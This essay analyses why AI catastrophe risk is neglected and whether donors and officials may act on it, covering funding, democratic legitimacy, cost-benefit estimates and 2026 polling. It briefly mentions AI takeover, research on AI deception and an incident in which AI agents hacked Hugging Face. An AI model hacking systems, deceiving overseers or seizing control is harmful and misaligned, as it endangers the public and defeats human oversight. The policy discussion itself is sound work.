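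Richard Posner, a US appeals judge, explained why governments also fail to prepare for rare disasters in The Jerusalem Post's *Panic & predictability* (2006), written a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills an average of 2,500 a year, which would justify spending a good deal on warning systems. But the chance that it strikes during any one four-year term is only about 4%, so a politician who does nothing will probably escape blame. Officials can attend to only so many matters, so they ignore risks below some threshold. Countries also wait for one another to pay for protection they would all share. Posner gave the example of NASA, which spent $4 million of its budget of over $10 billion on mapping dangerous asteroids.

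Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Later research summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* suggests that legislators underestimate voters' interest in prevention. Politicians may therefore neglect prevention partly because they misjudge voters, although people who have seen a flood may value prevention more than people who have only heard of AI takeover.

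Government procedures can add to the neglect. In the United States, a White House office checks the costs and benefits of major regulations that agencies propose. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) points out that this review does not cover an agency's decision to propose nothing, which for many catastrophic risks is the decision that matters most. It recommends a separate process to examine these risks and possible responses.

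Rarity alone doesn't make people ignore a danger, since Americans rank terrorism high although it kills few of them. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argued that public concern depends on experience. Disasters that people remember vividly worry the public more than they worry experts, while catastrophes that nobody has lived through worry experts more. He called the neglect of such catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource. Societies have no chance to learn from a catastrophe they don't survive, as they can from watching a shared pasture deteriorate.

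Wiener blamed three things in particular. People cannot easily call to mind something that has never happened, their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, and the threat of punishment does little to deter anyone from causing a disaster that would leave no one to punish them.

These explanations fit AI catastrophe well, but they would fit an imaginary catastrophe equally well, because nobody has experienced that either. Wiener noted in his 2005 review that people can imagine more and more catastrophes, without limit, as they consider smaller probabilities. Public neglect therefore cannot show which of them deserve money.

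### Neglect for good reasons

80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if others neglect a problem "for bad reasons". It considers undervaluing future generations a bad reason. Good reasons would be that the danger does not exist or that nobody can do anything about it.

A low ranking can reduce both the estimated danger and the money spent on it, so the two effects have to be combined. Suppose it lowers a specialist's estimate from 10% to 9% and leaves the field with half the money it would otherwise have. If halving the money doubles the good done by the next dollar, that dollar does about 1.8 times as much good (0.9 × 2) as it would have if the public had been worried. If the ranking justified cutting the estimate to 5%, the two effects would cancel out. If donors have fully made up for the public's lack of interest, the ranking slightly weakens the case for spending.

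The judgement of informed critics, such as foundations that examined AI catastrophe and declined to fund work on it, would be better evidence than public opinion that the danger is unreal. There is also reason to expect specialists to rank a danger like AI high whether or not it is real. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* observes that people who study existential risk tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Suppose ten new dangers each seemed at first to have a 10% chance of ending humanity. If researchers could fully understand nine of them, they would probably find that most were harmless and stop worrying about those. The tenth would stay at 10% and rise to the top of the list simply because nobody could study it properly. That 10% might still be the best estimate available, but the high ranking would be weak evidence that the tenth danger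 was unusually serious, and research that could settle the question would be especially valuable.

A danger can also be real but intractable. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health but has few researchers trying to prevent it, partly because many scientists think it is too hard. If extra resources would solve none of a problem, its tractability is zero and so is the product, however neglected the problem is.

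Nuclear philanthropy shrank partly because a major funder judged its own goals unrealistic. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) recounts that the MacArthur Foundation announced its withdrawal in 2021, having decided that it was no longer realistic to aim to halt production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate it by 2025. MacArthur had supplied about half the field's philanthropic money, according to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*. One foundation's failure to meet an ambitious target doesn't show that smaller projects would achieve nothing, and the hundreds of applications since then suggest that many people disagree with MacArthur's verdict.

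The tractability of AI safety is harder to judge, because nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. Coefficient Giving says it is finding many opportunities it is excited about, but a funder is not a neutral judge of its own grants. Some evidence suggests the work is useful. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, to help analyse the breach. That shows demand for the expertise, but it does not show that the work can prevent an AI takeover.

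Critics also argue that the framework gives too much weight to neglect. *Against neglectedness* makes this case against 80,000 Hours, and *Evaluation frameworks* stresses that donors mainly want to know how much good their own contribution will do. Neglect is only a rough guide to that. If a field has a long list of equally good projects, the millionth dollar does as much good as the first. And when a project needs $10 million before it can achieve anything, the first million achieves nothing unless someone provides the rest.

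AI safety may be shorter of grantmakers than of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* warns that for each grantmaker a funder doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving likewise says that staff time is its main constraint. If so, an extra person who can judge proposals does much more, and an extra dollar much less, than the field's budget suggests.

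### Research, policy and rising concern

Low concern may reduce the money available for detecting deception in AI systems without making that research any harder. For a campaign for a costly new law, it can both reduce funding and make success harder. Suppose low concern halves the campaign's funding, which doubles the value of the next dollar, but also makes each dollar a fifth as effective. The next dollar then does 60% less good than it would if voters cared. Measures that officials can adopt without much public attention, as they do on many low-salience issues, are an exception.

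As the public becomes more concerned about AI, these effects should reverse. More people will offer money and labour, so neglect will be a weaker reason to prioritise AI catastrophe, while policy work will get easier. But if people worry mostly about jobs, they may demand retraining and unemployment benefits, which would leave catastrophe prevention about as neglected as before.

Funding has tripled since 2025. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does about a third as much good as it did then, unless the danger or the chance of reducing it has grown. A specialist who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% last year would need to put it at 30% now for the next dollar to do as much good. For someone who was already at 40%, a higher probability alone can't make up the difference, because three times 40% would exceed 100%. Better research methods could make up some of it.

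More money is probably on its way. Smith reports that the new AI fortunes could produce about $40 billion of giving a year. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would roughly double the field's current funding. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models how much of this wealth might reach the field, which depends on whether owners can sell their shares, how fast they give and which causes they support. Donors who expect this money should count some of it when they judge how neglected the field is. Coefficient Giving concludes instead that money is worth more now than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and grow.

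### Restraint or action

Some people treat low public concern as a reason to hold back, and others treat it as a reason to act. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on how scholars study human extinction, emphasises democratic governance of that research, which suggests caution when a small group pursues priorities that most people do not share. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that supporting causes with a strong ethical case but no majority behind them is "exactly the right role" for philanthropy.

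Low public concern is a reason to give AI catastrophe more attention when people have overlooked the danger rather than considered and rejected it, the field is short of resources, more resources would help, and the work imposes little on anyone who has not agreed to it. Privately funded research into AI deception can meet all of these conditions. The case for holding back is stronger when a project spends public money or restricts what people may do, or when the public has considered the risk and judged that other things matter more.

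A donor can consistently fund research now and wait for public support before backing a halt to AI development. It would be inconsistent, though, to cite neglect as a reason to give more when concern is low, and public agreement as a reason to give more when concern is high, without subtracting for the money that concern brings in. Donors who chose AI in 2024 because so few others were funding it should now compare it again with nuclear risk, where most of the promising proposals still have no funder.

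## May officials act on a danger that voters do not put first?

Officials, unlike donors, spend other people's money and can make people obey, so they need a better answer when someone asks who authorised them.

Officials may clearly act on some dangers that voters do not put first. Governments inspect restaurants, maintain sewers and track asteroids, though hardly any voter ranks these first. A list of top issues can include only a few of the thousands of things a government does. The question is harder when preventing AI catastrophe would noticeably deprive citizens of something, such as money for hospitals or access to a useful technology, for reasons most of them do not share.

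### The case for democratic control

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the academic study of existential risk. They argue that it grew out of three beliefs that few people combine. Transhumanism values developing enhanced or artificial successors to present humans. Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do now.

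In one survey of philosophers, only 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men and that the median age was in the early thirties.

These beliefs affect what the field counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe included a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, so it covered both a nuclear war that killed everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress. Most people would probably call only the war a catastrophe.

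Values also affect the choice of remedy. Ord's *The Precipice* recommended research into making advanced AI safe, rather than delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp think this recommendation reflects either a belief that nobody can stop the technology or a desire to have it. People who believe technological progress is humanity's purpose will see delay as a danger, while others will worry about development moving too fast.

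Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments would do in the name of survival. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing cameras and microphones, as protection against technologies that would let a few people destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster.

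They conclude that proposals for reducing existential risk should go through deliberative assemblies and wait for the approval of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk. The objection holds even if specialists have estimated every probability correctly, because what counts as a catastrophe and what people should give up to prevent one are questions of value, on which specialists have no special authority.

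### Where the objection is weaker

Cremer and Kemp concede that being unrepresentative does not make a moral view wrong. Opponents of slavery were once a minority. But they argue that relying on a single unusual outlook is risky when nobody knows which outlook is right.

Much of the case for preventing AI catastrophe does not depend on that outlook. People can want to avoid being killed without being transhumanists, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would probably agree that humanity should avoid extinction. Their objection is strong against a government that would sacrifice living people for future space settlements, but much weaker against one that wants to keep its citizens alive.

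Minorities of every kind also set research agendas. In the online discussion of *Democratising Risk*, one commenter pointed out that animal rights, Christian and civil rights funders all support people who share their aims. Cremer and Kemp anticipated a version of this reply and answered that scholars of existential risk also seek political influence. Their ideas have appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General, and a think tank has passed their advice to the British government. But doctors and farmers advise governments too. Public control matters most when officials turn advice into law, whoever gave it. (Whether private donors give this particular minority too much influence is a separate question.)

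Another critic in that discussion complained that the paper ignored how hard it is to include future generations in democratic decisions. If extinction is bad partly because of the lives it would prevent, a vote among the living leaves out most of the people with a stake in the result.

Democratic control would not necessarily mean less caution. Cremer and Kemp note that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping measures, and that many people complain the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. An assembly on AI might demand stricter limits than specialists do.

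### Delegates, trustees and experts

Political theorists have long disagreed about how closely representatives should follow the wishes of the people they represent. A delegate does what constituents want, while a trustee uses independent judgement in their interest and answers to them at the next election. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his hard work. Under the delegate model, a minister who fears AI catastrophe may try to persuade voters but should spend according to their priorities. Under the trustee model, the minister may act first and explain the decision to voters afterwards.

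Voters find it hard to hold trustees to account for how they handle rare catastrophes. They can judge a minister's record on schools by how the schools perform. But if a minister funds work to prevent an AI takeover and no takeover happens, voters cannot tell whether the money helped. If a takeover does happen, there may not be another election in which to judge the minister. Voters therefore have to judge the minister's reasons instead of the results, and they can do so only if the minister publishes the estimates, the criticisms and the costs before acting.

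Some philosophers favour epistocracy, which gives knowledgeable people more formal power. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argued that citizens have a right to competent government and that ignorant voters violate it. He suggested, among other things, giving extra votes to people who could show basic political knowledge. David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He argues that people who exercise power must be able to justify it to everyone with a reasonable outlook, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. This disagreement extends to AI catastrophe, where a sceptic and a specialist would choose different expert panels.

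Hélène Landemore defends democracy by arguing that many varied people can make better decisions than a few clever ones. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, describe two theorems that support such arguments. According to one, a group with diverse ways of thinking beats a group of experts under certain conditions, because someone can usually find an improvement when the others get stuck.

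The other is the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns majority votes on questions with a right answer. Suppose 101 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 voters it will almost always be right. If each person has only a 45% chance, a majority of the 101 voters will be right about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 voters the majority will almost always be wrong.

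Neither theorem supports the case for democracy unless the participants are competent enough. Few voters have studied AI takeover, and their opinions are not independent, so their errors are unlikely to cancel out. Schmidt and Barrett point out that experts may not be much better than lay people at predicting the far future. If so, the case for relying on experts alone is weak too.

### Why citizens cannot just set the ends

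A common compromise is for citizens to choose the ends and experts to advise on the means. With measles, for example, citizens can decide that fewer children should die of it, and doctors can recommend a vaccine. This works because the goal is clear, the vaccine costs little, and doctors agree about what it does.

Nearly everyone wants to avoid AI catastrophe, but people disagree about how much to give up to make it slightly less likely. Ord proposed that humanity first reach safety and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that choices about the future cannot wait that long. Nobody can guard against dystopia, for instance, without first deciding what would make a society dystopian.

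Choosing how to reduce the risk also involves value judgements. Research grants, licences for AI developers, a moratorium and worldwide surveillance might all make catastrophe less likely, but they would burden different people in different ways. An expert who recommends whichever measure reduces the probability most has already judged how much the loss of freedom and technology matters.

Experts also disagree about the facts. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts put the chance of extinction from AI at nearly eight times the superforecasters' figure. An official who picks one group to advise on means is making a political choice, especially since many people who know the most advanced systems in detail work for the companies that build them.

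Officials could instead ask experts to describe several policies, including how much each might reduce the risk, who would bear the costs, and how far informed critics disagree. Elected politicians would then choose a policy and revisit the choice as evidence came in. This would let them go well beyond the public's ranking without handing the decision to specialists.

### Should some decisions be out of voters' reach?

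An elected government that takes AI risk seriously may lose office before its policies have time to work. Some philosophers therefore want institutions that protect long-term interests more reliably. Schmidt and Barrett define institutional longtermism as the view that we should often give significant weight to institutions' expected effects on the distant future.

They ask whether governments that acted on longtermism would still be legitimate, that is, have the right to rule. Common theories of legitimacy require the consent of the governed, a fair democratic procedure, or laws that officials can justify to all reasonable citizens. A longtermist policy that most people neither chose nor agree with could fail all of these tests.

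Schmidt and Barrett consider the reply that a government may be able to justify preventing extinction without mentioning the distant future, since extinction would also kill people now alive. They also consider Ross Mittiga's argument, made about climate change, that a severe enough emergency can make normally illegitimate powers legitimate. They note that few theorists would agree with Mittiga, and they warn that a permanent state of emergency could itself lead to lasting tyranny.

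Others argue that future people are among the governed, so a democracy that ignores them falls short of its own ideals. Critics answer that present governments do not rule future people, who can repeal any law they dislike. This is a good answer for most laws, but it fails for policies that lead to extinction, because no one would be left to reverse them.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that longtermist institutions could not remain democratic. To resist short-term pressure, these institutions would have to be permanent, make irreversible decisions, base their authority on expertise, be insulated from voters, and put future people ahead of present ones. Democracy requires that officials regularly face election, later majorities can reverse earlier decisions, rulers answer to the people they live among, and the future stays open. They give the example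 of a constitutional rule requiring a 90% majority to change AI safety protocols, which would bind citizens in 2075 to the judgement of people in 2025.

That is a convincing argument against the 90% rule. The rule might also be dangerous, because protocols written for today's AI could soon be out of date. But a commenter objected that a longtermist might want these five features without needing them. A law that a bare majority can repeal still does some good while it lasts. The commenter also suggested that a government could devote, say, a tenth of public resources to the long term and leave the rest to ordinary democratic decisions.

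Schmidt and Barrett concluded only that it was far from obvious whether longtermism and democracy conflict. Gregory and Maheshwari also overstate this position by presenting the pair as insisting that the two are compatible. Anyone who values reversibility has a strong reason to prevent a lasting AI takeover, after which no majority could reverse anything. An official can act on that reason through laws that voters can still undo.

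Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, question whether justice requires democracy. They start from John Rawls's theory of justice, which asks what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their place in society, including their generation. Rawls thought they would choose equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote for each citizen. Porter and Gibbons argue that people who might belong to any generation would care a great deal about existential risk, and would know that democracies suffer from ignorant or irrational voters and a focus on the short term. These people would therefore have a reason to stop treating democracy as a requirement of justice and to permit experiments with other systems.

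The experiments could include epistocracy or government by citizens chosen by lot, but every system would have to respect Rawls's other liberties, such as freedom of conscience. Porter and Gibbons compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. The other horses might be worse off, but a gambler still has reason to doubt that this one will win. They do not claim to know which system would handle existential risk best, or that their argument outweighs the reasons for equal votes.

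A claim this limited is hard to refute but gives officials little practical help. The experiments could not compare systems by waiting to see which ones prevented extinction, so they would have to measure something else, such as how well each system planned ahead. An experiment that took away people's right to vote might also be hard to end, because people could no longer vote to restore it. If the experiment became a permanent dictatorship, it would have caused one of the catastrophes Ord's definition covers.

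The existing evidence does not favour authoritarian government. Schmidt and Barrett report that authoritarian states have poor environmental records. They knew of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. The correlation could partly reflect other features of democracies, such as wealth. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) also defends existing institutions, arguing that longtermists have underestimated what the ordinary liberal toolkit can do for the far future.

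### What citizens would pay for their own safety

Officials may not need a new theory of democracy to justify spending more on AI risk. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the benefits to Americans now alive could justify the US government doing far more to prevent catastrophes. They use cost-benefit analysis, as federal agencies already do for road safety and pollution.

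Shulman and Thornley advise against basing government policy on the vast number of people who might live in the future, because this could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. For example, a government might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and keep it. This is a claim about feasibility, but they also think longtermists have a moral duty to respect other citizens' preferences.

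Their calculation relies on the value of a statistical life, the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would pay $7 million in total to prevent one expected death. Agencies estimate this value from surveys, purchases such as bicycle helmets, and the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

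Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, they put the chance of one at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so each American's risk of dying in a catastrophe over the decade is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

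They then propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. Their cost estimates total about $320 billion over ten years, but they use $400 billion to be cautious. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of this. They assume the whole programme would cut the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.

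| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| Expected American deaths avoided | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of avoiding them | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 | $646 billion |
| Share of the benefit for Americans now alive | 80% × $646 billion | $517 billion |

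The programme passes the test even if only the last row counts. Some of the other inputs are cautious too. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, whose main figure is $11.8 million. The 7% is the higher of the two discount rates that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use. With $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point cut in the risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

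The whole programme would cost each American about $120 a year, and the AI part about $3. Voters can think $3 a year is reasonable without putting AI first. This is the best reply to Cremer and Kemp, because it requires no belief in transhumanism or total utilitarianism and gives no weight to distant generations.

Cost-benefit analysis does not settle every value judgement. It mostly counts deaths, but Friedman found that Americans' spending priorities follow unfairness and government responsibility much more closely than deaths. And someone who pays for a bicycle helmet has not agreed to pay the same amount for an equal reduction in risk from AI. The analysis can show that prevention is in citizens' interest, but they still have to authorise it through elections and budgets.

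Shulman and Thornley would also count what people are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. They argue that longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but should commit not to press governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens would pay. Otherwise, people might reasonably fear that longtermists in government would sacrifice them for the future.

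### How low could the probability be?

The weakest inputs are the probability of catastrophe and the amount by which spending would reduce it. On the figures in the table, the $400 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. The AI part, at $10 billion, breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 1 in 65,000. The next table shows what share of the AI risk this smaller reduction represents under different estimates.

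| Chance of AI catastrophe in 100 years | Chance per decade | Share of the risk that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord) | About 1% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | More than all of it |

The case for spending $10 billion thus holds easily even if the risk is ten times lower than Ord's estimate. If it is a hundred times lower, the research would have to remove about a seventh of the risk to justify its cost, which is a lot to expect. If it is a thousand times lower, the research would not be worth the money even if it made AI perfectly safe. The superforecasters' estimate of about 0.4% by 2100 lies between the second and third rows, so even that estimate gives officials some reason to spend the money if the research is at least moderately effective.

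There is little evidence that the programme would work. Shulman and Thornley defend the reduction of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they don't measure the programme's effect.

Safety research could also do harm, for example by making AI companies confident enough to move faster. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 12,000 chance of causing one. The net reduction in risk is 1 in 60,000, which barely passes the test. A slightly higher chance of harm would make the research a bad investment, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities accurately enough to tell.

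Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's 10% as the chance that at least 5 billion people die, but it also includes outcomes in which AI takes control and most people survive. On the other hand, they leave out AI disasters that kill fewer people. Spreading the risk evenly over a century may also understate the danger in the next few years, when Paul Christiano expects much of the risk to fall.

Very high probabilities cause a different problem. If a policy cut the chance of catastrophe this decade by 10 percentage points, the same method would value it at about $65 trillion, or nearly $200,000 for every American, which is more than most people could pay. The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, so officials cannot simply scale it up to large ones. Someone who accepts Christiano's "coin flip" could still defend drastic measures, but would need a different argument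 and much clearer public consent than a $3 research programme does.

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue, in work summarised by the American Economic Association, that governments should consider all possible catastrophes together because each one affects which other risks are worth taking. The benefits of prevention measures can also overlap. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, either safer laboratories or better pathogen monitoring alone would cut a 1% risk to 0.5%. Once one is in place, adding the other removes only a further 0.25 percentage points. An official who valued each measure separately and added up the results would count some of the benefit twice.

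### Who agreed to the risk from AI?

So far, the demand for public approval has applied to people who want to prevent AI catastrophe. But Cremer and Kemp base it on the principle that those who bear a risk should decide whether to take it, which also applies to AI developers. If advanced AI could kill everyone, the companies building it are exposing billions of people to a danger that those people never approved.

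The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so they can hardly call the danger imaginary. Regulators often limit the lifetime risk from chemicals to one in a million, and even a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from AI would be a thousand times that limit.

Views that otherwise limit government power also support the argument. Schmidt and Barrett explain that libertarians often allow the state to stop one person from threatening another's physical safety. Republican theorists (in the philosophical sense) think people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. If nobody could stop a company from releasing a system capable of taking over the world, the company would have such power over everyone.

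People do not consent to a risk of extinction by using a chatbot, though developers might argue that they do. Developers might also argue that elected governments have allowed them to continue. Permission from a government counts for more, but only where voters have a say in the decision and some idea of what they are accepting. People in Kenya or Peru have no vote in the countries where most of the leading companies are based.

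A better reply is that every society allows some risks without asking each person affected. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and requiring everyone's consent would ban nearly all new technology. But most people benefit from driving, society licenses drivers, and no single crash can destroy a country. The comparison therefore supports letting AI development continue under rules that match the size of the danger, but not letting developers decide for themselves what risk is acceptable.

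Delaying AI could also cause deaths if it delayed new medical treatments, and the people who died would not have consented either. Officials therefore impose risks whether they do nothing or stop all AI development. They can ask developers to disclose what they know, show that their systems are safe enough, and pay for independent tests, as governments require of many other dangerous industries. Developers, who create the risk, would then bear most of the costs.

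Sceptics who put the chance of catastrophe near zero will see hardly any risk to consent to. They can still accept a requirement to test that belief before developers release more powerful systems, provided the tests are cheap compared with the benefits of AI.

The consent argument does not give AI risk specialists the final say. If citizens understood the danger and accepted it in return for the benefits, a specialist who had relied on the argument could not consistently ask officials to overrule them. But their choice would not settle the matter for people in other countries, who would bear the same risk without a vote.

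## Does broad support for AI rules amount to a mandate to prevent catastrophe?

Officials who need public authorisation to act on AI can point to polls in which large majorities of both US parties favour AI rules. But a mandate has to be strong enough to justify a policy's content and drawbacks, and pollsters seldom ask about either.

### What people have agreed to

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if that slowed AI development. Another 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for maintaining rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

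The word "maintain" in Gallup's question implies that rules already exist, so someone could agree without wanting a new law. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so a person worried only about stolen medical records had a good reason to say yes. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

Polls from 2026 come closer to the measures that specialists discuss. *AI backlash is coming for elections* (Feiner, 2026) cites an Ipsos poll in which over 60% of both Republicans and Democrats thought that the government should regulate AI for economic stability and public safety, and that development should slow down. In late September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this.

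AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in the same week. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of them thought AI was moving too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Earlier that month, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported majority support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

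People usually answer such questions in a few seconds, without hearing the opposing case. The best evidence that support holds up when people hear counterarguments is *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against several proposals, after experts on each side had checked the material. Majorities of 59–69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. But 77–84% found the arguments in favour convincing, and 79% ended up supporting a government test that AI programs must pass before anyone can use them, compared with 81% in March 2024.

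That stability suggests a real preference, although the participants came from opt-in online panels. The question covered AI that makes important decisions about people, such as in hiring and health care. The test would check for bias, illegal behaviour and security weaknesses, and a system could pass it and still be able to escape human control.

### What voters put first

In October 2026, AP-NORC asked adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that 85% chose the economy, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. AI's share is substantial, but respondents could choose several issues, and it falls sharply when they can choose only one.

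The table compares this result with two others. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which registered voters answered in their own words. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) covers likely voters in closely contested congressional districts.

| Question | Date | AI | Another issue in the same poll |
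|---|---|---|---|
| Which issues are among the most important to your vote? | October 2026 | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| What one issue should local candidates talk about? | July 2026 | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| Which issue should Congress make its top priority? | May 2026 | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |

Gallup's results look similar. The economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities in October, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). In the same survey, 30% called data centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for Iran.

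Voters also had no obvious party to turn to. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, while 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. On the other 11 issues in the survey, the share who agreed with neither party was never above 33%. But the AI result depends on offering "neither" as an answer. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would. Most people will pick a party if pressed, but their choice may reflect party loyalty more than knowledge of the party's AI policy.

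### What a mandate requires

In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1990) criticised the idea that winning an election proves voters endorsed the winner's policies. People choose a candidate for many reasons, and a ballot does not record them. Yet Ronald Reagan's supporters claimed a mandate in 1980, when he won just under 51% of the vote.

Suppose a candidate promises three policies, each supported by a different quarter of voters and opposed by everyone else. If those supporters vote only on the policy they like, the candidate wins 75% of the vote, even though 75% of voters oppose each policy.

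A poll avoids this problem by asking about one policy at a time. However, it also removes the need to choose between policies.

A poll shows something like a mandate only if people back a specific measure, know roughly what they would give up for it, and still back it after hearing the case against it. Hardly any law fully meets this standard; few voters know what is in a budget, for example. It therefore makes sense to apply the standard most strictly to measures that impose heavy burdens, such as a ban on building more powerful AI.

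### Where approval falls short of authorisation

Gallup and Quinnipiac both mentioned slower development as a drawback, but for the 64% who think AI is developing too fast, a slowdown is a benefit. Even if all of them were supporters in Quinnipiac's poll, they would account for only 64 of its 86 points of support. The other 22 points would have to come from the remaining 36% of adults, so at least about six in ten people who did not think AI was too fast would still accept a slowdown in return for safety standards. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from two different samples, but it suggests that support extends well beyond people who already want slower development.

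A more serious drawback would be losing ground to other countries. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted rules even if AI slowed, at least 59% must have held both views (80 + 79 − 100), but respondents did not have to choose between them. An older poll by America's New Majority Project found that mentioning the threat of Chinese leadership in AI could weaken support for restrictions, although only a minority wanted rapid development even then. The argument may have less force now. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of US adults in AP-NORC's poll rated competing with China as a highly important aim of AI policy, far fewer than said the same of human control.

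The questions hardly mention other drawbacks. People may assume that AI companies will pay for safety standards, and they may not mind, since 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. They might answer differently if the question mentioned more expensive software or a delay in new medicines.

People also agree less on who should act than on what should be done. Nearly everyone in Gallup's survey (97%) thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% wanted the US government to write rules for the companies, about the same share as wanted the companies to write them together. On testing, 72% chose independent experts and 48% chose the government. People could pick more than one answer, so these groups overlap. Even so, an official who cites the 97% as support for a new federal regulator is counting many people who did not choose the government.

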